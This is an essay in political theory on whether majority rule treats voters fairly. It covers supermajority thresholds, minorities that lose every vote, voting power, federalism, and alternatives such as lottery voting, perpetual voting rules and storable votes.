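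In *Counting the Many*, Schwartzberg objects to supermajority rules as disrespectful. Democracies presume that citizens' judgments have equal merit, and she thinks a rule that gives some judgments more weight affronts the dignity of citizens whose judgments get less. In British Columbia in 2005, a proposal for a new electoral system won a majority in 77 of 79 districts and 57.7 percent of the vote, but failed because it needed 60 percent. The U.S. Equal Rights Amendment failed in 1982, three states short of ratification, and seven votes in three state senates would have changed the outcome.

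Her third case seems to favor a higher threshold. In November 2008, 52.3 percent of California's voters approved a constitutional amendment that ended same-sex marriage there, a few months after the state's supreme court recognized it as a right. A threshold of 60 percent would have defeated the amendment. Schwartzberg agrees that couples who had to cancel their weddings had reason to object, but warns them against trusting supermajorities. If their opponents had amended the constitution before the court ruled, the same threshold would have protected the ban. American senators used the filibuster, which in effect requires three fifths of the Senate, to obstruct civil rights laws.

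A supermajority rule is anonymous, but it gives more weight to judgments against change. If change needs 67 votes out of 100, 34 opponents can stop 66 supporters, so each opponent offsets nearly two supporters. This would matter less if people were equally likely to find themselves on either side, but they can often tell in advance which side they will be on, especially if the status quo reflects a conception of the good.

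Suppose the town has an established church, which 60 residents want to disestablish and 40 want to keep. If changing the law takes 67 votes, the church stays established, and the threshold stops the state from treating believers and unbelievers alike. In a town with no established church, where 60 residents want one, the same threshold prevents establishment and so helps the state treat both groups alike. Substantive neutrality therefore can't support a higher threshold in general, because whether the threshold promotes neutrality depends on the existing law.

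### The defence of supermajority rules

Michael Rappaport, who has defended supermajority rules with John McGinnis, accepts in Law & Liberty that a breach of neutrality needs a justification and thinks there are several. One is that special interests disproportionately favour spending laws, so a higher threshold for spending corrects an existing bias. Another is that constitutional provisions have to last a long time and are hard to repeal, so they should be of higher quality than ordinary laws. Rappaport also compares a supermajority rule to the resolutions of people who know they overeat and so make it harder for themselves to decide to eat. These arguments rest on his view that we should judge democracy by its results, and that an abstract notion of equality is not a good enough reason to use an inferior system.

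The comparison with overeating is the weakest part. Someone who goes on a diet sets the rule, bears the burden and gets the benefit. In a vote of 60 to 40, the people burdened by a high threshold may never have agreed to it.

The argument about special interests is more serious, but it depends on facts about legislatures. A higher threshold gives more power to the last few legislators whose votes a bill needs. If a bill has 60 votes out of 100 and needs 67, its supporters must win seven more, and those legislators can ask for favours in return. *A fiscal Constitution with supermajority voting rules* welcomes the attention McGinnis and Rappaport give to procedure but calls their conclusions incomplete, because they did not examine the supermajority requirements that had already operated for years.

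The defence of a higher threshold is stronger for constitutions. McGinnis and Rappaport, in *Originalism and the Good Constitution*, say that a text approved by supermajorities has special value in a democracy because its support is unusually wide. A model that Goodin and List use helps to test the related claim that such a text is more likely to be good. Suppose there is a fact about whether a proposal is good enough, the chances are even before the vote, and 100 voters judge independently, each with the same probability of being right. If that probability is 60 percent, a vote of 54 to 46 makes it more than 95 percent likely that the majority is right. If it is 51 percent, the same confidence requires 87 votes. The sensible threshold could therefore vary widely with the voters' reliability, and the calculation assumes that voters do not influence each other, which is false of every real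 electorate.

The model also treats the two sides alike. If we want to be 95 percent sure before adopting a proposal, we need a further reason not to demand the same certainty before rejecting it. For juries, the presumption of innocence is such a reason. Schwartzberg accepts a bias in jury trials and for a small set of civil and political rights that protect people's ability to form their own judgments. *When Should the Majority Rule?* draws a similar line between the American Bill of Rights, which protects individual rights, and rules like the filibuster, which protect the interests of legislative minorities but arguably not their rights.

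Stability is a reason that applies to more cases, because people need to know that the law will not change every few months. Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, complains that Schwartzberg accepts this and then brings back the bias she objected to, by favouring constitutional amendments that pass the legislature twice with a delay in between, followed by ratification. But if 60 people out of 100 want an amendment and don't change their minds, a delay only makes them wait, while a threshold of 67 can stop them for good. Majority rule is also somewhat stable without any special provision because, as Ganghof notes, passing laws takes effort and people tend to prefer what they are used to.

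A quota rule can set a high threshold without favouring the status quo, because it applies the same threshold to both options. Goodin and List, who propose such rules, prove that no rule can combine a veto for minorities, equal treatment of the options, and ties only when the votes are equal. Majority rule lacks the veto, the usual supermajority rule treats the options unequally, and their proposal produces more ties.

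How bad this is depends on whether there is something reasonable to do in a tie. Goodin and List imagine a mild drug that the state licenses if it is 90 percent certain that the drug works, and bans if it is 90 percent certain that the drug does more harm than good. In between, shops may sell it as a folk remedy without official approval. In a federation, a tie could leave the question to the member states, which may not have had a common status quo. Similarly, the town could let each street decide about its trees. It could not divide the decision about an established church this way, because the town as a whole must either have one or not.

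## Minorities that lose every vote

When a town must have a single law about its church or its trees, somebody loses, whatever voting threshold the town adopts. The argument for majority rule is strong when people don't know in advance which votes they will lose, but much weaker for people who know they will lose every vote.

### Nine independent voters

Suppose nine people vote independently on a proposal, and each is as likely to vote for it as against it. A vote is *decisive* if changing it would change the result. Ann's vote is decisive when the other eight split 4–4. They can vote in 256 ways, and 70 of these are even splits, so the probability is 70/256, or 27 percent. In the remaining 186 cases, Ann's vote doesn't affect the result, and she agrees with it half the time. She therefore gets her way in 70 + 93 = 163 of the 256 cases, or about 64 percent.

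According to the Rae–Taylor theorem, no other rule gives voters like these a better average chance of winning. The political scientist Douglas Rae proposed the result, and Taylor (1969) proved it in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. If the nine needed six votes to pass a proposal, their average chance would fall from 64 to 61 percent, and if they needed all nine it would be barely above 50. A dictator would win every time and everyone else half the time, for an average of 56 percent.

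Majority rule produces the most wins in total because, however people vote, siding with the larger group satisfies more of them than siding with the smaller one. If the voters are all in the same position beforehand, each can expect an equal share of that total. Only the equal share depends on how people are likely to vote. When opinions follow a fixed pattern, majority rule still produces the most wins, but they may all go to the same people.

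Counting wins also ignores how much people care. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, find that majority rule is often still best for everyone when people care to different degrees, but that other rules can be better for everyone when preferences are correlated. For example, suppose three friends know that two of them will want one thing and the third another, but not who the third will be. Winning is worth 1 to each of the two and 10 to the third. Majority rule always produces a total of 2, while a coin toss produces either 2 or 10, an average of 6. All three would choose the coin toss in advance.

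### A bloc of five

Saunders considers a group of nine in which five people always vote together. The five are a majority by themselves, so none of the other four is ever decisive. Majority rule still meets all of May's conditions in this case.

The four may still get their way when they happen to agree with the five. If the bloc is equally likely to take either side and the four vote independently, each of the four wins half the time. On average, seven of the nine get what they want, compared with 5.7 when everyone voted independently. By the Rae–Taylor standard the group does better, although four of its members have lost all their influence.

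Saunders mentions a real example, Luxembourg in the European Economic Community of 1958. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in its council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal that needed a qualified majority had to get 12 of the 17 votes. The other countries' votes always added up to an even number, so they either reached 12 without Luxembourg or had at most 10, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. This happened because of the weights, whereas in Saunders's own example the votes are equal and the problem comes from how people use them.

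Saunders's nine voters have equal *a priori* voting power, which is power before anyone's preferences are known. The usual measure, named after Lionel Penrose and John Banzhaf, is the probability of casting a decisive vote if everyone else votes at random. It is 27 percent for each of the nine. But the four outside the bloc have no *a posteriori* voting power, which takes account of how people are actually likely to vote.

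May's conditions equalize only a priori power, which is a voter's chance of being decisive when everyone else votes at random. Anonymity alone is enough for this, because if exchanging two people's ballots never changes the result, neither person can be decisive more often than the other. Formal neutrality concerns the options and does not make the voters more equal. A rule that requires six votes out of nine is not formally neutral, but it also gives every voter the same a priori power, 22 percent.

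The philosopher Niko Kolodny defends the a priori measure by arguing that whether people have equal opportunity should not depend on how others use their opportunities. If you apply for a job, my chances of getting it fall, but I still have just as much opportunity to apply. Wodak replies with the case of an unpopular child at a school dance, who can moonwalk whatever the others do but can't dance the rumba without a partner. Influencing an election is more like the rumba, since nobody can do it alone. The comparison is good, but it also suggests an answer to Wodak, because nobody owes the child a partner.

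Wodak also argues that unequal chances of being decisive are a problem only when a country divides its voters into districts, and that a single national count would remove the problem. Such a count would address the difference between a Georgian's vote and a Californian's in the contest for control of the Senate. It would not help Saunders's four, who have no influence even though their group has no districts.

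### Three complaints

The aesthetes, who lose every vote to the town's 75 economizers, could complain that they have no influence, that they never get what they want, or that they live under laws based on somebody else's conception of the good. These complaints are separate, though people often have all three at once.

One of the four voters outside the bloc might happen to want whatever the bloc wants, and so be satisfied without having any influence. Or suppose a town lies on both banks of a river and votes on where to put a school, a clinic and a bus station. Residents of the more populous bank win every vote, so those on the other bank never get what they want. But both groups want the same facilities nearby, so neither is imposing a way of life on the other. By contrast, a town might establish a church by 51 votes to 49 and then divide along different lines on every other question. The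 49 will win plenty of other votes, but they still live under an established religion that isn't theirs.

In Saunders's example, eight people face eight decisions, and the same five disagree with the same three each time. If the majority always wins, each of the five gets their way eight times, which makes 40 satisfied wishes. If the groups share the decisions in proportion to their size, each of the five gets their way five times and each of the three gets their way three times, which makes 25 + 9 = 34. The total is six lower, but everyone gets their way on some decisions.

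Saunders describes these wishes as "units" of self-determination. An editor of the journal objected that people may determine their own affairs by taking part in a vote, whether or not they win it. Saunders answers that everybody would then have self-determination under any democratic rule, so self-determination can't be a reason to prefer majority rule.

Goodwill may not be enough to get from 40 to 34. Even if all five agreed that the three should sometimes win, Saunders sees no way under majority rule to coordinate which of the five should switch sides and when. Eight people could perhaps arrange it by talking it through, but millions of voters with secret ballots could not. This is one reason for interest in other procedures, such as lottery voting.

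### Why a fixed majority is different

In *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), the legal scholar Lani Guinier describes a mostly white high school in Chicago where the students voted on the music for their prom. The Black students' favourite songs lost, so they held their own prom. The procedure looked fair, and every student's vote counted equally. Guinier argues that majorities deserve to rule only if their membership can change. People who may need the losers as allies in the next vote have a reason to take them seriously, but a fixed majority doesn't. She proposes that groups sometimes take turns, and she favours voting systems that let people cast several votes for the option they care about most.

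One objection is that a minority may keep losing because its ideas are bad. Few people think the Ku Klux Klan should sometimes get its way in proportion to its numbers. Saunders replies that the Klan's policies are wrong because they are unjust, and would be equally wrong if most people supported them. Other groups lose because they find it hard to explain what they care about to people from a different culture. This seems right, but someone then has to separate unjust demands from merely unpopular ones before deciding which minorities deserve more success.

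The political theorist Charles Beitz asks for less than proportional success. In *Political Equality* (1989), he argues that a fair procedure is one that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept, and that giving people equal power is not enough to make a procedure fair. People can reasonably refuse a procedure that is likely to neglect their important interests, but not one that merely leaves some of their wishes unmet. By this standard, the aesthetes would have a better case about pollution than about the old fountain.

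Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that democratic decisions have less authority over a persistent minority, even if the majority has violated none of its other rights. He thinks institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can see for themselves. An equal vote normally does this, because overriding a vote would put one person's judgment above another's. But a persistent minority lives in a society that others have shaped entirely to suit themselves, and its members can see that their own interests had no part in it.

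Christiano's argument is the closest to the complaint about conceptions of the good. It also helps explain why the people on the smaller bank of the river have a less serious grievance than a religious minority. They have a long walk to the clinic, but they don't live in a town organized around someone else's idea of how to live.

### Is there power in numbers?

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh thinks that members of a persistent minority have less power as individuals, even when their votes have equal weight. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), Abizadeh argues that majority rule can therefore conflict with political equality and that equality sometimes requires formally unequal institutions such as federalism.

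It is difficult to show where the inequality lies. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine a jurisdiction with 2,000,001 white and 1,000,000 Black voters that regularly votes on white supremacy. All the white voters support it and all the Black voters oppose it, so it always passes. No individual voter, white or Black, is decisive, because changing one vote would not change the outcome. The same is true in the town, where an economizer who switched sides would only change the tally from 75–25 to 74–26. If influence means casting a decisive vote, neither the economizers nor the people they outvote have any.

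Abizadeh's solution is to give partial credit to votes that are on the winning side without being decisive. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, Abizadeh's summary of this measure, explains that Black Americans and French-speaking Canadians would have less voting power than others if their votes had only equal formal weight. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025) defends the underlying idea that someone can help cause an outcome without making a difference to it.

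Ingham and Kolodny answer that partial credit does not produce the inequality. To measure a person's power, we ask what would happen if that person voted either way while everyone else voted as they actually do. A white voter and a Black voter would each get partial credit for voting for white supremacy and none for voting against it, so their scores are almost identical.

The scores differ only if we assume that when one white voter changes sides, the others do too, because whatever changed that voter's mind would have changed theirs. Ingham and Kolodny think this is the wrong way to measure power. Suppose a boss threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union if the vote fails, so every worker votes against it. If one worker had voted for the union because the boss had never made the threat, the others would have voted for it too, and the union would have won. But it would be "a cruel joke"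 to tell the workers that each of them therefore had the power to bring in the union with the others' help.

They also describe a group of five in which a voter who usually loses has more power than one who usually wins. On each question, there is a 40 percent chance that voters 2 and 3 side with voter 1 against voters 4 and 5. Otherwise, the other four all oppose voter 1. Voter 1 therefore loses 60 percent of the time, and voter 5 wins 60 percent of the time. But whenever voters 2 and 3 agree with voter 1, the other four votes are tied and voter 1 decides the result. Voter 5's vote is never decisive, because the other four always split 3–1. Voter 1 has more power even when voter 5 gets partial credit for being on the winning side. Their argument works for any probability above 3/23, or 13 percent, and below one half.

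The criticism seems correct about individuals, but it leaves an inequality between groups. White supremacy would have failed if all the white voters had opposed it, whereas the Black voters could not have changed the result even together. Ingham and Kolodny accept this and agree that Black voters have an objection, which may be that the laws oppress them. The aesthetes can likewise complain that they have no influence as a group. Individual aesthetes have better complaints about what the town does to them.

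### Federalism and equal influence

Federalism can help a minority that lives in one place. *When Should the Majority Rule?* explains that it shields local majorities from national ones. French speakers are a minority in Canada but a majority in Quebec, where they can pass laws about schools and language. Black Americans are a minority in every state, and Southern states used their powers to protect segregation for decades. If the 25 aesthetes all lived in one quarter of the town, letting each quarter decide would give them their trees. If they were spread evenly over four quarters of 25 people, the economizers would outnumber them about 19 to 6 in each.

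Federalism also creates new minorities, such as English speakers in Quebec. Wodak makes a similar point about districts, which usually contain a mix of people and so let local majorities dominate local minorities. Whether a formally unequal institution makes people more equal therefore depends on where they live. In *Does Political Equality Require Equal Power?*, Mráz (2023) argues that permanent minorities should have equal status, but that securing it should compromise equal power as little as possible.

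A different proposal is to look at how much influence people actually use. Most theorists define political equality as an equal opportunity for influence, so someone who doesn't bother to vote has no complaint. Wodak (2024), in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, rejects this definition because of a law in force in Australia from 1962 to 1983. First Nations adults had the right to vote in federal elections, but the law exempted them from the duty to enrol that applied to everyone else. Turnout in these elections was about 95 percent overall and, by many accounts, much lower among First Nations citizens. Wodak argues that the exemption made them less equal by reducing their actual influence, even though it took away none of their opportunities.

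Wodak holds that the state must treat citizens as equal co-authors of the law. It may not try to make some of them less likely to vote, and it should take reasonable steps to get everyone to participate, such as making voting compulsory for all. This would help minorities that lose partly because many of their members don't vote. Wodak notes that marginalized people often vote less because they feel alienated, and repeated losses may well be one cause of that alienation.

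Compulsory voting would not help the aesthetes, who all vote already. First Nations people are 3.8 percent of Australia's population, so the rest of the country could easily outvote them even if they all voted. To answer their complaint, an equal share in writing the law would have to mean more than equal turnout. But if it means an equal effect on the results, majority rule often can't provide it.

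### When the majorities change

The traditional reply is that persistent minorities are unusual because people disagree along many different lines. Robert Dahl argued in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) that American policy came mostly from bargaining among minorities, not from rule by a single majority. Nicholas Miller, in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, shows that when there is more than one issue, there may be no majority that wins on all of them. If two issues each divide people almost evenly, and people's views on the two are independent, slightly more than a quarter of the voters win both, slightly less than a quarter lose both, and the rest win one and lose one.

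The share of people who lose every vote depends on how much the minorities overlap. The town votes 75 to 25 on each of four decisions. If opinions on the four were unrelated, on average only one person in 256 would lose all four votes. Because the same people lose each time, the actual share is one in four, under the same voting rule and with majorities of the same size.

McGann's point about finding allies also applies here. Groups that care about different things can trade votes, and the winners know their partners may leave. But this helps a minority only where the majority can break up, and the economizers' majority cannot.

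In *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, Stojanović (2026) replies to Abizadeh that frequent referendums decided by simple majority can, under certain conditions, solve the problem of persistent minorities. Everyone belongs to several groups at once, so a person who loses one vote as a member of a linguistic minority may win the next as a tenant or a cyclist. Stojanović thinks the problem is worse where people vote only to elect representatives every few years.

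This is a better answer to the complaint about never winning than to the complaint about living under other people's conceptions of the good. A Swiss Muslim who voted with the majority on pensions, roads and military aircraft would have won often, but the constitution would still forbid minarets.

### Who loses in practice

In *Who Loses in American Democracy?* (2009), Zoltan Hajnal used exit polls and a sample of mayoral elections to count how many voters in each demographic group had voted for a losing candidate. Black voters were consistently more likely to lose than voters in other groups, except in elections to the House of Representatives, where districts are small enough for Black voters to be a majority in some.

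Hajnal's measure is about candidates, so it doesn't show who got the laws they wanted. A group can elect its own representatives and still lose every vote in the legislature, which was one of Guinier's main worries. In *Dangerously Divided* (2020), Hajnal also looked at policy and concluded that race matters more than class in determining who loses in American politics.

In *Minorities and Direct Legislation* (2002), Hajnal, Elisabeth Gerber and Hugh Louch studied California's ballot propositions, which let people vote directly on laws, and found that most Black, Latino and Asian American voters were on the winning side overall. This supports the idea that majorities change from one issue to the next. But minority voters, and Latinos especially, did much worse on the few propositions aimed at minorities, so an average over all votes can hide losses on the questions that matter most to a group.

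The best evidence on how majorities treat an unpopular group comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to hold referendums on whether foreigners could become citizens. Voters received a short description of each applicant. In *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner (2013) compared these descriptions with the results. The share of "no" votes was about 40 percent higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from northern and western Europe. Country of origin mattered more than applicants' language skills or integration.

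In 2003 the Swiss Federal Court ruled against putting naturalization applications to a secret ballot, partly because rejected applicants were entitled to reasons. Many municipalities then had to hand the decisions to their elected councils. In *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), Hainmueller and Hangartner followed about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009 and found that naturalization rates rose by about 60 percent after councils took over. The increase was larger for more marginalized groups and in places where voters were more hostile to foreigners.

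The applicants could not vote under either system, so the change gave them no voting power. The citizens who had turned them down also elected the councils. Hainmueller and Hangartner's explanation is that councillors had to justify a rejection and a court could overturn it, whereas a voter could reject anyone for any reason. A duty to give reasons protects people whom a majority rejects out of prejudice. It would protect the aesthetes less, since a council of economizers could truthfully give the cost of trees as its reason.

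## Other rules that treat voters and options equally

A different voting rule might get the aesthetes their trees, though a duty to give reasons would not. If majority rule is neutral because it treats voters alike and options alike, any other rule that does both has an equal claim to be neutral. May's theorem does not exclude all such rules, because it covers only those that turn the ballots from a single vote, each marked for x, for y or for neither, into a definite result. It does not cover rules that use chance, take account of earlier votes or let people show how much they care.

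### Lottery voting

In *lottery voting*, everyone votes and one randomly drawn ballot decides the result. Ackerman conceded that such a lottery would suit his principles. Saunders argues that it has most of the features that make May's conditions attractive. In his view, it fails those conditions only because May limited himself to rules that always give the same result for the same ballots, a restriction May did not explicitly justify.

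We can restate the conditions in terms of p, the probability that x wins, which under lottery voting is x's share of the ballots. Exchanging two people's ballots leaves p unchanged, so the rule is anonymous. Reversing every ballot changes p to 1 − p, so the rule is neutral. The rule is decisive because the draw always produces a winner, even when Ann votes for x and Bob for y. It satisfies only a weaker form of positive responsiveness. With 100 voters, switching one vote to x raises p by one percentage point, whereas May requires a single vote to turn a tie into certain victory.

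A coin toss would also treat voters and options equally, but it ignores the ballots, and Saunders does not count it as democratic. Many rules lie between lottery voting and majority rule, which is equivalent to drawing all 100 ballots. For example, the clerk could draw three ballots and follow the majority, which would give the town's 75 economizers about an 85 percent chance of winning each vote. This rule also treats voters and options equally, so equal treatment alone does not determine how many ballots the clerk should draw.

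The philosopher Claudio López-Guerra has considered drawing a random group of voters before the election and letting only them vote, after a course of education. Saunders, in *Combining Lotteries and Voting*, prefers to hold the draw after everyone has voted, partly because people who know in advance that their votes will decide the election are easier to bribe or threaten.

If the town draws one ballot for each of its four decisions, the aesthetes have a 25 percent chance of winning each one. They have a 32 percent chance of losing all four (0.75⁴), a 42 percent chance of winning exactly one, and a 26 percent chance of winning more. Over forty decisions, their chance of losing every time is about one in 100,000.

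Lottery voting gives fewer people what they want, on average, than majority rule does. Majority rule satisfies 75 people in each vote. Lottery voting satisfies 75 people three quarters of the time and 25 people the rest of the time, for an average of 62.5. Over four decisions, lottery voting satisfies an average of 250 wishes out of a possible 400, compared with 300 under majority rule.

In return, every resident has a 1 percent chance of casting the decisive ballot. Amar points out in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* that this chance, unlike the chance under majority rule, does not depend on how others vote.

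### Extremists and conflicting decisions

Under lottery voting, a small group of fanatics could occasionally win. Saunders replies that courts could strike down unjust laws, as they do under majority rule, and that a town could exclude options that get less than perhaps 10 percent of the votes. Some people also vote for extremists as a protest because they expect them to lose. Saunders cites a Palestinian voter who said he voted for Hamas only to shock its rival, Fatah, and would not have if he had thought Hamas might win. People might vote more responsibly if any ballot could decide the result, but this is a guess, because hardly anyone has used lottery voting.

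Lottery voting may also discourage compromise, since a group with some chance of getting everything has less reason to settle for half. Saunders takes this objection seriously and suggests public voting, so that people have to make unreasonable demands openly. The objection is stronger where parties would otherwise compete for voters in the middle, and weaker for the economizers, who have no need to compromise under majority rule either.

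On the other hand, lottery voting always rewards persuasion. Amar imagines a politician with 60 percent support who could try to please more people. The attempt has a 90 percent chance of gaining 30 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 30. Under majority rule, the politician is certain to win without the attempt, so making it is a foolish risk. Under lottery voting, the attempt raises the politician's chance of winning from 60 to 84 percent.

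Drawing a new ballot for each decision may also produce policies that don't fit together. Saunders answers that majorities can do this too, for example by voting for lower taxes, more spending on schools and more on defence when the country can afford only two of the three. A town could combine closely linked questions in a single vote, or announce the first result before voting on the second.

Amar raises the harder problem that the losers could propose the same thing again the next day. If the aesthetes forced a vote on the lime trees every month, they would have a 97 percent chance of winning at least once within a year. The economizers could then propose cutting the trees down, with a 75 percent chance of success. Saunders suggests protecting each decision for a period that voters choose when they vote on the decision. Amar thinks a ban on reconsideration would be a mistake because circumstances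 change, and hard to enforce because someone would have to judge how different a proposal must be to count as new. Lottery voting seems better suited to decisions that come up once or at fixed intervals.

Amar recommends lottery voting only for electing legislators, which happens at fixed intervals. Each district would draw one ballot to choose its legislator, and the legislature would decide on bills by majority. A group with 40 percent of the voters could expect about 40 percent of the seats, even if its members were spread evenly over the country, and redrawing the boundaries of equal-sized districts would not change that average. Amar would not choose a governor this way. If 2 percent of people vote for eccentrics, a legislature of fifty would have one eccentric on average, who would do little harm, but an eccentric governor could paralyse a state.

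In the town, a council of twenty elected by this method would have about five aesthetes, who would lose most votes 15 to 5. Amar expects minorities to do better in a legislature than in a referendum because its members have to listen to each other and bargain. The five could at least argue for the trees in person, but fifteen economizers who agree with one another would not need to bargain with them.

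### Equal roles without anonymity

Bartholdi and colleagues replace anonymity with the weaker requirement that every voter have the same role. They call a rule *equitable* if, for any two voters v and w, some rearrangement of the voters puts v in w's place without changing the result for any profile.

Suppose nine voters live in three districts, with voters 1 to 3 in the first, 4 to 6 in the second and 7 to 9 in the third. The side with more votes in a district wins it, and the side with more districts wins the election. If voters 1 to 5 choose x and the others choose y, x wins the first two districts and the election. If voters 5 and 9 then exchange ballots, x still leads by five votes to four overall, but y wins the election by taking the second and third districts by two votes to one.

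This rule is not anonymous, but no voter has a privileged position. Voters 1 and 2 can swap places without affecting any result, and voter 1 can take voter 4's place if their entire districts are swapped. The rule is also neutral and, if everyone takes a side, positively responsive. Like majority rule, it gives all nine voters the same chance of being decisive when everyone votes at random.

With many large districts, slightly more than a quarter of the voters can be enough to win, so the 25 aesthetes would fall just short however the town drew its boundaries. Other equitable rules allow smaller groups to win. Suppose the town arranges its 100 residents in a ten-by-ten grid. A side wins if it has every vote in at least one row and one column. Otherwise the majority wins. Two sides can't both do this, because every row crosses every column. A row and a column together contain 19 people, so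 19 aesthetes in the right places could win every vote.

Bartholdi and colleagues prove that for an electorate of any size n there is an equitable, neutral and positively responsive rule under which about 2√n voters can guarantee a win. No equitable rule lets fewer than √n voters do so. With 140 million voters, 2√n is about 24,000 and √n is about 12,000.

The lower limit is easiest to understand when the voters sit in a circle and the result stays the same if everyone moves round by the same number of seats. Let S be a group of s voters who can guarantee that their option wins. The voters sitting k seats round from the members of S can then guarantee a win too. The two groups must share a member, or they could vote for opposite options and both win. So for every k, two members of S must sit k seats apart (or, when k is zero, one member is counted twice). There are n possible values of k but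 only s² ordered pairs of members, so s² must be at least n.

A stricter test requires pairs of voters to have equal roles too. The district rule fails this test, because two people in the same district can't take the places of two people in different districts. For almost every size of electorate, majority rule is the only neutral and positively responsive rule that passes. If groups of six must have equal roles, majority rule is the only such rule for electorates of every size.

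Giving each individual an equal role is therefore not enough to justify majority rule, but there is a case for the stronger requirement of full anonymity. Under the grid rule, the aesthetes' success depends on where they sit, so whoever assigns the seats could decide the result. Bartholdi and colleagues treat resistance to this kind of manipulation as a separate question from equality. A defender of full anonymity could reasonably reply that equal roles are worth little to voters if someone else assigns their seats.

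### Taking turns and remembering losses

The simplest way to give the aesthetes their share is for the groups to take turns, with the economizers deciding three questions and the aesthetes one. This satisfies 250 wishes, the average under lottery voting, without the risk that the aesthetes lose all four. It violates anonymity in any single vote, because only one group's ballots count. Saunders thinks turn-taking is impractical where groups are not fixed, and expects people to manipulate the agenda so that they get to decide an important question. The aesthetes would want to decide the question about pollution, while the economizers would rather let them decide the one about the fountain.

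Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*, proposed rules that take account of past decisions without first sorting people into groups. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* gives the general aim, which is that a group with a given percentage of the voters should be able to control that percentage of the decisions. One of Lackner's rules, Perpetual PAV, gives each voter a weight of 1/(w + 1), where w is the number of earlier votes in which that voter got what they wanted. The option with the greatest total weight wins. In the town, this happens:

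| Vote | Weight of each economizer | Economizers' total | Weight of each aesthete | Aesthetes' total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75 | 1 | 25 | economizers |
| 2 | 1/2 | 37.5 | 1 | 25 | economizers |
| 3 | 1/3 | 25 | 1 | 25 | tie, which the clerk gives to the economizers |
| 4 | 1/4 | 18.75 | 1 | 25 | aesthetes |

If the clerk gives the tie to the aesthetes instead, they win the third vote and lose the fourth. Apart from ties, each vote is neutral and positively responsive. It isn't anonymous, since an aesthete's ballot in the fourth vote has four times the weight of an economizer's. Over the whole series, the rule treats people alike, because anyone with the same record would have the same weight.

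Under Perpetual PAV, the economizers could keep the aesthetes waiting by filling the agenda with uncontroversial questions. Suppose the town begins with a vote on which everyone agrees, such as thanking the clerk. All 100 residents now have one win, and the economizers win all of the next four votes. Lackner's Perpetual Consensus avoids this problem. After each vote it adds 1 to everybody's weight and then subtracts a total of 100, shared equally among the winners whose weight was above zero. If all 100 win, each gains 1 and loses 1, so the weights stay the same.

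Other rules limit how many votes in a row anyone can lose. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* describes a class of rules in which a voter's weight depends on the number of past losses. Under Lackner's Perpetual Reset, a loser's weight rises by 1 and a winner's returns to 1. With n voters, nobody can lose 2n − 2 votes in a row. This bound is useful for five friends choosing restaurants, but among 100 residents it still permits 197 consecutive losses.

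No rule can give everyone a proportional share in every case. Suppose four people make two decisions between x and y, and each wants a different combination: x then x, x then y, y then x, or y then y. Whatever the group chooses, one person loses both votes, even though half the group wanted the losing option each time. The same problem arises with sixteen people and four decisions.

Lackner also ran 10,000 simulations in which 20 voters, in groups of 14 and 6, made 20 decisions with five options each. One of the rules was a version of lottery voting that draws further voters when the first leaves more than one option open. It gave fewer people their proportional share than most of the perpetual rules. Lackner concluded that random rules are a poor substitute when a group makes only a few decisions. Luck has less time to even out over a few votes. The aesthetes, for example, have a 32 percent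 chance of losing all four.

But lottery voting gives nobody a reason to misstate what they want, whereas rules that reward past losers do. An economizer who is sure that the cheap option will win the first vote could vote for the trees, be recorded as a loser and keep a higher weight for later votes. If enough economizers do this, the records no longer show who has really been losing, and if too many do, the trees could win by accident. Lackner calls this the free-rider effect and regards it as inherent in the idea of fairness over time.

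### Storable votes

Perpetual PAV counts a win on the fountain the same as a win on clean air. *Storable votes* let people decide for themselves which questions matter most, by giving everyone the same stock of extra votes to use on any decision in a series. May's framework doesn't allow this, because a ballot there shows only which side a voter is on. If ballots also show how many votes each person is using, exchanging two people's ballots still makes no difference, reversing the votes still reverses the result, and an extra vote still breaks a tie.

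*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) gives an example in which a group of 55 people and a group of 45 disagree on three issues. Winning the first, second and third issues is worth 3, 2 and 1 to each member of the larger group, and 1, 2 and 3 to each member of the smaller group. Under majority rule, the larger group wins all three issues, for a total value of 55 × 6 = 330. If the smaller group won the third issue, the total would be 55 × 5 + 45 × 3 = 410. Vote trading would not produce this result, because the larger group already wins every issue.

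Storable votes help a minority only if each voter has enough extra votes, given the minority's size. Suppose each resident of the town has one ordinary vote on each of the four decisions and 12 extra votes to use as they like. The economizers have 75 × 16 = 1,200 votes, or 300 per decision if they spread them evenly. The aesthetes can put 25 × 13 = 325 votes on one decision, so the economizers can't protect all four. If each resident had only eight extra votes, the economizers could spread theirs evenly and never do worse than a tie.

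Casella and colleagues tested the method with students at Caltech, UCLA and Princeton, mostly in committees of five split three against two. Each committee made two decisions, and each student had two extra votes. The computer assigned each student a value between 1 and 100 for winning. The theory predicted that the minority would win about 19 percent of decisions if the values within a side were independent, and 25 percent if everyone on a side had the same value. The minority won about as often as predicted, and payoffs were also close to the predictions, even though the students often departed from the best strategy. They tended to cast more votes when they had more at stake, which was enough to get most of the benefit. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, reported a similar pattern.

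This is encouraging evidence, but a committee of five making two decisions is much simpler than a town with a full agenda. A real minority would have to guess which questions were still to come, and whoever set the agenda could delay the most important one until the minority had used its votes.

### What still favours majority rule

Majority rule still gives the most voters the outcome they voted for, and in a society whose divisions change from one question to the next, the winners change too. Saunders accepts that lottery voting has little point in such a society and recommends it only where a persistent minority would otherwise have no influence.

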